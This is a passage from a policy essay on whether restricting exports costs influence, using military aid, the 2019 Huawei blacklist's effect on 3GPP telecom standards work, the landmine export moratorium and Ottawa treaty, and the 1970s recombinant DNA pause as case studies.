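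With limited exceptions, more aid led to less cooperation. Governments that received military aid were less cooperative than those that received none. Aid sometimes succeeded, as when Georgia sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq after a large increase. The United States didn't use aid as a reward or a punishment. Cooperative recipients tended to get less in later years, and aid often rose after cooperation fell. Sullivan judges that reverse leverage fits this pattern best.

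No statistical model can fully separate cause from correlation, and aid is not the same as a sale. A buyer may feel less obliged than a recipient of aid, or may depend more on the relationship because it has spent its own money on it. "Cooperation" here also means conduct towards the United States in general, which is little evidence of whether a pilot checks for civilians before firing. Still, the period should have favoured the idea that arms bring influence, because the Soviet Union had collapsed, China didn't yet export much advanced equipment, and recipients had few other suppliers.

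Later work does not support the simple claim that aid buys cooperation. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* finds that aid meant to buy action against terrorists can work in some settings but backfires where the recipient has more pressing strategic priorities. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers a new explanation for the same negative correlation between conditional military aid and cooperation on security.

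### The arms-control reply

People who favour stricter arms export rules answer that supplying arms brings little influence unless the supplier enforces conditions. In *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, Ransom Miller (2026) argues that conditional aid tends to be the most effective kind, but that Washington rarely uses it for fear of losing partners to China, Russia or Iran. The partners know this and can threaten to leave. Miller's example is Israel during the war in Gaza. The Biden administration argued that steady support gave it the access to restrain Israeli conduct, but Miller judges that the administration restrained very little.

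Miller overstates the case in calling the research on conditions clear, given the 2026 finding about conditional aid. Miller's view and that finding can be reconciled if many conditions are not enforced. A recipient that has seen aid rise after defying earlier conditions has no reason to take the next one seriously.

The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) gives the fullest version of the reply and finds a contradiction in the slogan. If a buyer can easily replace American weapons, selling them never gave the United States much leverage, and if it can't, the United States can set conditions. The slogan also depends on a rival gaining reliable influence from the same kind of sale that has given Washington such unreliable influence.

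This argument is good but slightly incomplete. Some suppliers are easier to replace than others, and a seller might have enough leverage to secure a few useful promises but lose it by refusing to sell for long. CNAS had roughly this situation in mind when it recommended conditional exports. Leverage also depends on the weapon. Stimson lists four conditions that make switching suppliers difficult: a serious military threat, no domestic industry, few alternative suppliers, and dependence on one seller for parts and training. A country with American fighters usually meets several of these conditions, while one shopping for cheap drones may meet only the first.

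Even heavy dependence on a supplier doesn't guarantee good conduct. Saudi Arabia fought its air war in Yemen largely with American and British aircraft, and its strikes killed many civilians. This is a reason to doubt that buying American drones would make a country more careful.

American conditions on drones have had some effect, but the clearest example is France, a buyer that needed little supervision. At one point it had to ask Washington's permission before deploying its Reapers. The best evidence of leverage over a more difficult partner concerns fighter jets, and it involved a refusal to supply them. Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles in 2017 over American objections, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme. Turkey kept the missiles but had not activated them when Stimson reviewed the case in 2023, partly because it feared losing the American F-16s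 it still hoped to buy.

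## The Huawei blacklist and telecom standards bodies

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List. American companies could no longer send it chips or software without a licence. They also became afraid to talk to Huawei's engineers, who sat on the committees that write mobile network specifications, and some stopped attending committee meetings. The export control therefore kept some American participants out of the standards process, whereas a supplier of reactors or drones loses influence, if at all, when customers go elsewhere. For about a year, the claim that withholding a technology forfeits influence over its standards was almost literally true. The effect on the standards themselves is harder to find, and the government later fixed much of the problem without restoring sales to Huawei.

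### How engineers write a mobile standard

A Korean phone works on a Swedish-built network in Brazil because both follow specifications from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). *6G* (2024), a technical survey, counts more than 850 companies and other organisations as 3GPP members. They join through seven regional standards bodies, including an American, a European and a Chinese one. A multinational can join through more than one, and Huawei belongs to both the European and the Chinese bodies.

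3GPP issues its standards in large packages called releases. One group covers the radio link, another the core network and the phones, and a third the overall system and its services. Each has working groups for narrower subjects such as security. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, describes how they operate. A company submits a written proposal, known as a contribution. Engineers from other companies, often its rivals, criticise it, merge it with their own ideas and revise the text, usually without a vote, until no one maintains an objection.

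In 2016, Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and Huawei led rival groups of companies that wanted 5G to use different families of codes to correct errors in radio signals. 3GPP chose the codes Qualcomm backed for data and the ones Huawei backed for control signals. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had switched its support from Qualcomm's proposal to Huawei's, and its founder wrote that Chinese companies should be united. Money was at stake as well as national loyalty, because a company whose patented method gets into the standard can charge everyone who builds a phone. Reports from 2017 put Qualcomm's possible royalty at up to $16.25 a handset and Ericsson's at $5. In 2021, Huawei expected to charge $2.50.

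Companies that stay away lose influence in this system, even though votes are rare. Whoever writes a good first draft has a large influence on the result, according to ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023). A member that misses three meetings in a row also loses its vote, and gets it back only during the second meeting after it returns. The chair of a working group has some power too, because the chair judges whether the group has reached consensus and can call a vote if it hasn't, according to Baron and Kanevskaia's *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*. Experience in standards bodies is the best predictor of who becomes a chair, so a company that keeps its engineers at home for a year may still be less likely to have one of them chosen several years later.

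### When a conversation is an export

Under American export law, giving a foreign company technical information about how to develop or make a product can count as an export, even when it passes between engineers sitting at the same table. Published information is exempt, which covers much of what companies submit to 3GPP, because 3GPP posts formal contributions on a public website. The exemption doesn't cover the unpublished exchanges that also take place, as when engineers swap early drafts, explain test results in the corridor or answer questions about why a design works.

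Once Huawei was on the Entity List, American companies needed a licence to give it anything covered by the export rules, and officials would refuse one by default. An engineer who answered a Huawei colleague's question could in principle be breaking the law. ITIF considers this worry mistaken because standards work doesn't involve sharing confidential technology, but company lawyers were evidently less sure.

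The Commerce Department quickly recognised part of the problem and issued a temporary licence in May 2019 that allowed certain 5G standards work with Huawei, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024), a law firm's summary of the rules. The licence did not end the concern. In June 3GPP issued a statement about dealing with listed companies, and for a short time its chairs had to open meetings with a declaration about complying with American export rules. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which is responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, issued its own statement. Both organisations backed down after their members objected.

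On 19 August 2019 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (the new name of the bureau that had licensed encryption) posted an advisory opinion on when the exemption for published information applied to standards work with listed companies. According to ITIF, the opinion confirmed that various normal activities were illegal if Huawei was involved. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) reports that many American companies stopped taking part in working groups where Huawei was active, while Huawei kept attending.

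### Three exemptions

The government relented in June 2020, 13 months after the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) withdrew the advisory opinion and let companies share some technology with Huawei and its 114 listed foreign affiliates without a licence. They could share it only within a standards organisation, and only to help develop or revise a standard. The rule covered only the least restricted technology, which either had no specific entry on the control list or had one only for anti-terrorism reasons.

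Feldgoise and Sheehan reviewed comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations, sent to a government study of China's role in standards. Ten said the exemption was insufficient and wanted it to cover all standards work with every company on the list, because an American engineer who could now speak freely to Huawei might be sitting beside someone from one of the many other listed companies. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* quotes a speaker who had worked on the problem as saying that companies sometimes "don't even know who will be at the table until they get there".

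The September 2022 rule extended the exemption to every company on the list. It added software and some encryption, but *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, another law firm's note, quotes the bureau's warning that the encryption was for securing 5G networks, not for developing 5G products. In July 2024 the bureau took certain technology and software out of the export rules altogether when a company releases them for standards work, provided the standard has been published or its writers intend to publish it.

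| Date | What companies could share without a licence | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Certain 5G standards work, under a temporary licence | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| June 2020 | The least restricted technology, inside a standards organisation | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| September 2022 | The same technology, comparable software, and some encryption for 5G network security | Every company on the Entity List |
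| July 2024 | Certain technology and software for standards that are public or meant to be | Every company on the Entity List |

The last three were all "interim final" rules, which take effect immediately while officials collect comments. The government had wanted American companies to attend the meetings from the start, but it took more than five years to settle that they were allowed to, and then only provisionally.

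### Who filled the empty seats

The most direct study of the consequences is Qingqing Chen's doctoral dissertation at the Wharton School, *The Ripple Effects of Technology Outflow Restrictions on an International Ecosystem* (2023). The listing is a useful natural experiment because it broke off years of cooperation between Huawei and American companies for reasons unrelated to the merits of anyone's proposals. Chen found that the immediate effect of the sanctions was to reduce the American companies' influence on standards relative to Huawei's. Chen considered this surprising, since Washington had meant to protect American technology from Huawei.

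The second part of the dissertation, which Chen presented at the University of Hong Kong as *Who steps into the void?*, tracks standards proposals across 535 3GPP meetings from 67 active companies that were neither American nor Huawei. It tests two ways such a company might gain.

One effect is substitution. If American engineers stop working with Huawei's, each side loses a technical partner, and a third company with similar skills can take that partner's place. The other is brokerage. When two groups can't talk to each other, a company that talks to both has information each needs. Chen found evidence for both. Substitution was stronger for companies that already had social ties to the others. Brokerage was weaker when the two sides worked on similar technology, presumably because each could guess what the other was doing and had less need of a go-between.

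So some of the influence that became available went to third parties, but it matters which ones. Chen's category includes Ericsson and Nokia, whose home countries are on good terms with Washington, and Chinese companies other than Huawei. If Ericsson gained most, the United States lost an advantage to a friendly country, and the usual warning about rivals hardly applies. Some Chinese companies probably gained too. Lee-Makiyama and Baker argue in *US Sanctions Against Chinese 5G* that the sanctions helped state-owned ZTE, which stayed off the Entity List. American engineers could share information with ZTE that they could not share with Huawei.

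Chen's findings are the best evidence that the blacklist itself caused a loss, because Huawei's general rise can't easily explain a sudden shift after the listing. But the pandemic moved 3GPP's meetings online soon afterwards, in early 2020, which may have suited companies with large staffs and a lot of paperwork. The possible loss was also limited because 3GPP had finished the core of its first 5G release in 2018, so the blacklist could affect only the additions and improvements that followed.

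The third part of Chen's dissertation describes how companies responded to the political risk by cooperating more with others from their own country, which Chen calls "huddling." Patent data show a similar pattern. Koski (2026), in *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation*, studied 106,117 patent applications that 47 leading 5G companies filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8 percent had inventors in both the United States and China. When geopolitical fragmentation rose by one standard deviation, the likelihood of such a collaboration fell by 2.1 percentage points, or roughly a quarter. The decline was broadest among Chinese companies. Koski measured fragmentation by the worldwide fall in joint inventing between China and the West, so the estimate can't separate the effect of the Entity List from that of the wider conflict between the two countries. Koski also didn't measure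 whose text went into a standard, though engineers who no longer invent together probably find it harder to agree in a working group.

### Many proposals, fewer acceptances

People who fear Chinese dominance of telecom standards often cite the number of contributions. According to the 2019 count that ITIF uses, Huawei had submitted 19,473 to 3GPP for 5G, far more than anyone else. 3GPP approved a slightly smaller share of Huawei's contributions than of its main competitors'.

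| Company | 5G contributions, 2019 count | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 19,473 | 30% |
| Ericsson | 15,072 | 34% |
| Qualcomm | Fewer than Huawei | 33% |
| Nokia | Fewer than Huawei | 33% |

These percentages imply about 5,800 approved contributions for Huawei and 5,100 for Ericsson, so Huawei's lead shrinks from 29 percent to about 14 percent when rejected proposals are excluded. Each approved contribution counts the same, whether it is a new radio design or a corrected sentence. Results also depend on the period and the method. For example, Hellman and Peisa, who both work at Ericsson, say in *What It Takes to Lead in 6G Standardization* that the company has made more than 90,000 contributions to 3GPP over the years, thousands more than any other company.

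ITIF also cites an academic study of 3GPP in which Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely than established companies to get their contributions accepted. Experience and reputation seem to explain much of the difference, which should worry the Americans as well, because a company stops building both when it stops participating.

Leadership posts don't show a Chinese takeover either. In 2021, ITIF counted the chairs and vice-chairs held since 2011 in the 3GPP groups that deal with the overall system. Companies aligned with the Chinese regional body had held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs, while those aligned with the American body had held 5 chairs and 50 vice-chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia compared attendance at 3GPP, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Huawei was the first company to send the most attendees to all three. But most attendees came from Western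 countries, and the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees.

ITIF thinks people overrate the influence of chairs, who can arrange an agenda but can't get their own company's proposals approved. Baron and Kanevskaia consider chairs more influential and note that some have delayed or stalled discussions. Both may be right, since a chair can delay discussion of a proposal without being able to decide whether it is approved.

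### Did the ban kill America's voice?

ITIF's *Huawei Trade Ban Killed America’s Voice in Global Standard Setting Organizations* (2020) makes the strongest claim of damage in its title. It was published in May, a month before the first exemption, to press for one. The article explains well why the restrictions hurt American companies more than Huawei, but it gives no figures on how many of those companies had left the standards bodies or what they had lost. In April, Nextgov's *Former National Security Council Officials Flag Backlash From Commerce Blacklisting Huawei* (2020) reported a similar warning from former White House officials that American participation in 3GPP and the IEEE was suffering while Huawei stayed active.

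Eighteen months later, ITIF itself described a much stronger American position, so U.S. influence had been interrupted rather than lost. In its 2021 study, ITIF called Qualcomm a leading contributor to 3GPP and probably the leader in royalties. A representative of the American regional body headed 3GPP's coordinating group. At the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that formally approves 5G standards, the United States had over 40 percent more company members and associates than China. ITIF concluded that 3GPP was generally working well and that outcomes mostly appeared fair.

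Some of the harm has lasted longer. ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2023) reports that some standards bodies moved to Europe and elsewhere to escape American law. Several Chinese companies started parallel standards projects at home, many of them closed to foreigners. The same article reports that the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an American body that produces tests for comparing computers, ended the participation of Huawei and other listed Chinese firms. Some companies had dealt with the legal risk by leaving 3GPP themselves, whereas SPEC excluded the listed firms. The Americans kept their seats at SPEC, but they were now writing a standard without some of the manufacturers who would have to use it.

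Mobile networks have so far avoided such a split. In the South China Morning Post's *5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers* (2021), an official of the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, said that separate regional standards were unlikely and that Chinese participation was still growing. Ericsson's chief executive was more worried that year, but companies from both sides are now working on 6G in 3GPP.

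It is also hard to name a feature of 5G that came out weaker because Americans were absent. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argues that consensus keeps any one faction from forcing its preferences on a standards body, and that nobody has to use a bad standard anyway. The first point seems sound as long as someone is present to object, and Ericsson and Nokia were there throughout, with strong commercial reasons to resist Huawei. The second applies less to mobile networks, because a phone that ignores 3GPP's specifications can't connect to them.

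Most American companies also don't seem to think that China has been cheating. Only 3 of the 15 organisations in Feldgoise and Sheehan's review said Chinese participants were unfairly influencing procedures, and only one of those three described a specific incident. Twelve of the 15 wanted the American government to help pay for participation. By one estimate, an engineer who writes proposals and travels to meetings costs $300,000 a year. Expense probably keeps more small American companies out of standards bodies than export law did.

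### Selling and taking part

The US government could have stopped sales to Huawei without letting the company shape telecom standards unopposed. Refusing to sell and refusing to take part in standards work are separate decisions, and in 2019 the government made the second largely by accident. Under the present rules, an American company still needs a licence to sell Huawei a controlled chip, but its engineers can explain a proposed 6G feature to Huawei's engineers if the technology qualifies and the standard will be public. This exemption gives away little, because anyone will be able to read the finished specification. A government planning an export control could include such an exemption from the start.

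The separation is less complete in business than in law. ITIF's 2021 study traces success in standards bodies to years of research, which companies with a large market share can best afford. Lost sales could therefore slowly weaken American influence, even if every engineer is free to attend standards meetings. *Backfire* (Balbontin 2025), also published by ITIF, estimates that the controls on Huawei cost American suppliers more than $33 billion in sales. Huawei's share of the telecoms equipment market rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent in 2024, so it kept the revenue that pays for its standards work.

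American influence in 3GPP never depended on matching Huawei's sales of network equipment. When the blacklist began, the United States had no supplier with as broad a range of equipment as Huawei's, but Qualcomm could still bargain with Huawei over the design of 5G because it had done the research, held the patents and sent people to the meetings.

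## Landmines and recombinant DNA, where restraint came before the rule

In October 1992 the United States stopped exporting antipersonnel landmines, and five years later 122 governments signed a treaty banning them. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain genetic experiments, and two years later the American government issued safety rules that many other countries imitated. Neither outcome fits the usual argument against withholding, because in both cases a strict rule followed the restraint and no rival wrote a looser one. The United States did lose control of the landmine treaty, but that was because it wanted to keep using mines after it had stopped exporting them.

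### The moratorium of 1992

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes near. It is cheap, and most types stay live for years after the soldiers who laid them have left. In the early 1990s, most of the mines in the worst-affected countries, such as Cambodia, Afghanistan, Angola and Mozambique, had come from foreign suppliers or foreign armies, so campaigners and governments targeted exports first.

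The United States sent more than 5.6 million antipersonnel mines to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992, not counting direct commercial sales, according to Human Rights Watch's *Export and Transfer of Landmines*. On 23 October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium on these exports that Senator Patrick Leahy had written, and Congress later extended it several times. *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, from Leahy's office, describes the moratorium as the first law by any government to prohibit the export of these weapons.

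France and others soon followed. In December 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to adopt export moratoria, and Humanitarian Practice Network's *Campaigns to Ban Anti-Personnel Mines* lists Germany, Israel, South Africa, Spain and Argentina among those that did. Some moratoria were partial. The International Committee of the Red Cross's list, *Moratoria on exports of antipersonnel mines as of March 1996* (1996), shows that Russia's applied only to mines that do not self-destruct, and only for three years.

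American exports were too small for their loss to cause a shortage. Landmine Monitor (1999), a report from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, cites an American government estimate that the world made at least 190 million antipersonnel mines between 1968 and 1993. Recorded American exports come to about 3 percent of that, so any effect the moratorium had came from the example it set.

It is hard to say how much the 1992 moratorium influenced other governments. Landmine Monitor counts it among the first significant steps towards a ban, and other moratoria followed. But the campaign for a ban also began that year, and the Humanitarian Practice Network credits the later moratoria to the United Nations resolution and pressure from campaigners. Some governments would probably have acted without that example.

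The United States had led by giving up landmine sales, but several of its allies were soon giving up the mines altogether. Belgium outlawed their production, use and export in March 1995. That September, as the Congressional Record shows, France announced that it would halt production and start destroying its stocks, and Austria's army renounced use. The Senate had voted 67 to 27 for a one-year moratorium on American use, but the armed forces wanted to keep their mines.

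### Did anyone else sell the mines?

Landmine Monitor identified 34 countries that had exported antipersonnel mines. By early 1999, all but Iraq had at least declared that they had stopped, and 22 had signed the treaty. Its researchers found no significant shipments between countries in 1998 or early 1999, and military specialists thought there had been none for about four years. If a substitute supplier had stepped in after 1992, the researchers should have found its shipments.

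Declarations are easy to make, and the Chinese and Russian ones covered only some types of mine. Multinational Monitor (1998) noted that a government can drop a self-declared moratorium whenever it likes, and that many of these countries lacked the export controls or the will to check their factories. Iran said it had stopped exporting in 1997, yet a few years later deminers in Afghanistan found hundreds of Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. Small secret sales are hard to trace, but Landmine Monitor (2025) had not conclusively documented a single transfer between states from its first report in 1999 until late 2024. A trade in millions of mines would have been difficult to hide for 25 years, because deminers record what they find.

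Landmine Monitor credits the campaign, and the stigma it attached to the weapon, with keeping others from taking the business. Money probably mattered too, because a simple mine costs a few dollars and an exporter stood to earn little while attracting a great deal of criticism. A company that sells armed drones has much more reason to ignore disapproval. Many armies also had large stocks of mines already, and by the 1999 estimate, 108 countries held more than 250 million antipersonnel mines between them.

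Where buyers replaced imported mines, they did so by making their own. The number of countries making antipersonnel mines fell from 54 to 16 by 1999, but Myanmar kept making them, and its army has used them every year since. India's state factories have made copies of two American designs, and a South Korean company copied a third. Armed groups make improvised mines, which caused 2,077 recorded casualties in 2024, more than the 1,540 from manufactured antipersonnel mines. Home production probably limited what ending the trade could achieve, because a buyer who can build something nearly as good in a workshop doesn't need a rival exporter. But it didn't help anyone promote a looser rule, since countries that made mines only for themselves had no customers whose conduct they could shape.

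### Exceptions refused at Oslo

The existing forum for such weapons, a United Nations convention on conventional arms, worked by consensus. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict antipersonnel mines, for example by requiring that ordinary detectors be able to find them. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa a year later to sign one. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) secretariat, support for a ban grew from about fifty governments to more than a hundred.

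The United States came late to the drafting. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank that favoured the ban, complained that the Clinton administration largely ignored the preparatory meetings and then arrived at the final session, in Oslo in September 1997, with five amendments that the others had to take as a package. They included:

- an exception for the Korean peninsula, where American and South Korean forces relied on minefields
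- a waiver for anti-tank systems that contained antipersonnel mines
- an optional delay of nine years
- a right to opt out of the treaty

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of these demands, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, wanted an early ban with no exceptions. The Americans dropped the Korean exception and asked for the nine-year delay instead. When the conference refused that too, the Americans left the talks, avoiding a vote they expected to lose. China, Russia and India had not taken part, except in some cases as observers.

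The American delegation had little leverage at Oslo because nobody there wanted American mines, and it could offer only its signature. The other governments preferred a treaty without exceptions, even if the United States stayed out, to one that included the United States and several exceptions. Ban supporters feared that one exception would encourage other states to demand their own, the Arms Control Association reported before the conference. Before the talks opened, many of the governments and campaigners in favour of a ban would have preferred the Americans to stay away if they meant to change the text substantially, according to the association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said afterwards that they "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

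President Clinton said that he would not send soldiers abroad without doing everything possible to protect them, and that the treaty gave the armed forces too little time to replace their mines. These are respectable reasons, and South Korea's border is a hard case for a ban. But both reasons concern the use of mines, which the United States had never given up.

The export moratorium does not seem to have weakened the American position. France and Belgium had also stopped exporting before the talks, yet both stayed in, signed, and helped to settle the text. Unlike the United States, they had accepted that they would give up the weapon themselves. More American sales probably would not have helped either, because buyers that joined the treaty had to destroy their mines, and a threat to stop supplying them would have given the United States no leverage.

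The Americans probably lost some influence by arriving late, as latecomers do in the committees of engineers that Büthe and Mattli describe. If their delegation had spent the year in the preparatory meetings, it might have won a longer transition, though probably not the exception for Korea.

The final treaty was stricter than the one Washington wanted. It bans the production, stockpiling, transfer and use of all antipersonnel mines. It also extended limits on production to countries that had not adopted them voluntarily. Of the 36 former producers that had signed by March 1999, when the treaty came into force, 17 had not restricted production before signing, even as a statement of policy.

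Clinton's alternative, according to The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*, was for the United States to seek a worldwide export ban at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, starting with Russia, China and Iraq. The conference needs consensus, and an Australian diplomat who consulted its members in 1998 found none. In 2004 the second Bush administration announced another attempt, this time to ban only the export of mines that do not self-destruct. By then several members of the Ottawa treaty had said they could not agree to a weaker standard than they had already accepted. Washington had moved to a forum that included Russia and China, but it won no agreement there.

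The United States still kept some influence. The older convention's rules on detection and self-destruction still bind it and other countries outside the Ottawa treaty, and for many years the American government gave more money for mine clearance than any other. The treaty also influenced the United States, which refused to sign it but obeyed most of it. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that for decades the United States made no new antipersonnel mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, used none.

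### The treaty loses members

The United States, which had led the way in stopping exports of antipersonnel mines, made the first transfer that Landmine Monitor could document. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine, which had asked for them to slow Russian assaults. As a member of the treaty, Ukraine had promised never to acquire any. At least 29 countries expressed concern.

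Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No member had withdrawn before. All five cited the danger from Russia, which never joined and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Ukraine can't withdraw during a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members say the text doesn't allow this. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), Ukraine has since made and used new mines, some dropped by drones. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during the same period.

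UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, who defended leaving on the grounds that any war would bring mines to Polish soil and the only question was "whether they would be Russian mines or also our own". She credited almost three million Ukrainian mines with delaying the Russian advance in 2022. Her claim is hard to reconcile with Landmine Monitor, which reported growing signs of Ukrainian mine use only for 2024 and 2025, on an unclear scale.

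Her argument resembles the warning that a rival will sell what we withhold, but it is about fighting at a disadvantage and has little to do with who sets the rules. Russia ignored the landmine standard that others had agreed on, and some of its neighbours decided that they could no longer safely obey it, but Russia has not persuaded anyone to adopt a standard of its own. A ban that leaves out the most likely enemy is easy to keep in peacetime. Poland and Finland were hesitant even then, and both became full members only in 2012.

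The trade in antipersonnel mines may now revive. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Iran's defence ministry has been advertising two types for export. If these sales go ahead, the restraint on exports will have lasted about thirty years, and American shipments to an ally will have been the first clear breach.

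Current American policy points the same way. An interim policy from the Department of War (2025), formerly the Defense Department, took effect on 2 December 2025. It sets no geographic limits, and it replaced Biden administration rules that let American forces use antipersonnel mines only in defence of South Korea. Regional commanders may authorise use. The mines must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that makes them inert, and the department says it will transfer them only as American law provides. A review was due to produce a permanent policy within 90 days, but none appears to have been published. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition, which reports visual evidence that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa treaty doesn't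 cover such mines.

Landmines and other abandoned explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar and Syria accounted for half of them, and neither has joined the treaty.

### A pause in the laboratory

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to make it routinely. They cut DNA with an enzyme, joined a foreign gene to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria then copied the gene each time they divided.

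*E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, another Stanford biochemist, had planned in 1971 to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into these bacteria. Other biologists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect someone. Berg couldn't rule it out, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such strains did not already exist in nature. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They advised caution, but not a pause, in joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder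 of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

So they withheld a technique only for some uses, and nobody refused to supply a customer. Cohen came close to conditional supply, however. Many laboratories wanted his plasmid, and by his own later account he asked recipients to agree not to use it for the experiments that caused most concern.

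About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists from the United States and more than a dozen other countries, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed at first. Watson now wanted to end the pause without new rules, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any guidelines would become law. On the last evening a group of lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill, and this seems to have focused their attention.

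The final statement let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, urged his colleagues to breed. The statement still advised against a few experiments, including copying genes from the most dangerous microbes.

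NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary well-run laboratory, to P4, the kind of building used for lethal viruses. They also graded the bacteria, and for the middle grade, no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory and carry the foreign DNA. These requirements were stricter in several respects than the Asilomar statement.

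Britain had started on its own rules in 1974 and set up a national advisory group two years later. Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe then adopted rules modelled on the American or British ones. The British version was at least as strict as the American one. From 1978 the law required everyone in Britain, including companies, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA experiments, whereas the American guidelines bound only those who took federal money.

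NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. No one had fallen ill, and tests suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. Scientists had also grown impatient and companies had become interested, so the safety evidence was probably not the only influence. But it was sensible to start with strict rules while nobody knew the risk and loosen them as scientists learned more.

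### Why no rival took the lead

The formal pause lasted about seven months. A rival who began work when Berg's letter appeared would have had barely enough time to master the technique before everyone else resumed. The letter also did not restrict most experiments, so the leading laboratories kept learning during the pause and risked falling behind on a few projects, not in the field as a whole.

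No one is known to have broken the pause, and few laboratories could have taken advantage of it. The work needed purified enzymes, suitable plasmids and people who knew how to handle both, and many of those people had signed the letter calling for the pause or worked with someone who had. A biologist who ignored the letter would have depended on them for materials and for approval of the resulting paper. Scientists also compete largely for credit, and claiming credit for the experiment would have meant admitting to it.

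Funders reinforced the scientists' voluntary restraint. NIH could withdraw a grant, and in Britain the Medical Research Council told the scientists it funded to stop. Funders kept this power after the pause ended. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid before NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the episode still became a scandal when *Science* reported it.

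By then there was money to be made, and the rules began to affect who made it. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to copy the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, the British military research site, because it needed a P4 laboratory. Genentech, a new company that Boyer had helped to found, beat the group with a gene built from chemicals, partly because the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA. The guidelines thus shifted the competition towards a method outside their scope. The Harvard scientists went abroad for stricter containment, contrary to the usual warning that researchers will leave for a laxer regulator.

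The Soviet Union ignored the voluntary limits on recombinant DNA research, although its scientists attended Asilomar. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the Soviet government approved a large secret programme in 1973 and 1974 to develop biological weapons with the new genetics. The programme is a grave example of what a voluntary rule can't stop, but the pause did not cause it, since Moscow's decision came first. A secret programme also can't set a public standard, because outsiders don't know it exists and so can't copy it.

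### What the biologists left out

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research wrote the first draft of the rule, which gave them influence that most people who withhold a technology don't have. Critics thought they had too much. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in May 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it, and that they were making public policy in private.

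Susan Wright, a historian of science, took this further in *Molecular Politics* (1994). The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. That left laboratory accidents, a problem that biologists could solve with equipment and weakened bacteria, and on which they were the obvious experts. Once the danger was defined this way, it followed almost automatically that the work could continue and that biologists should supervise it.

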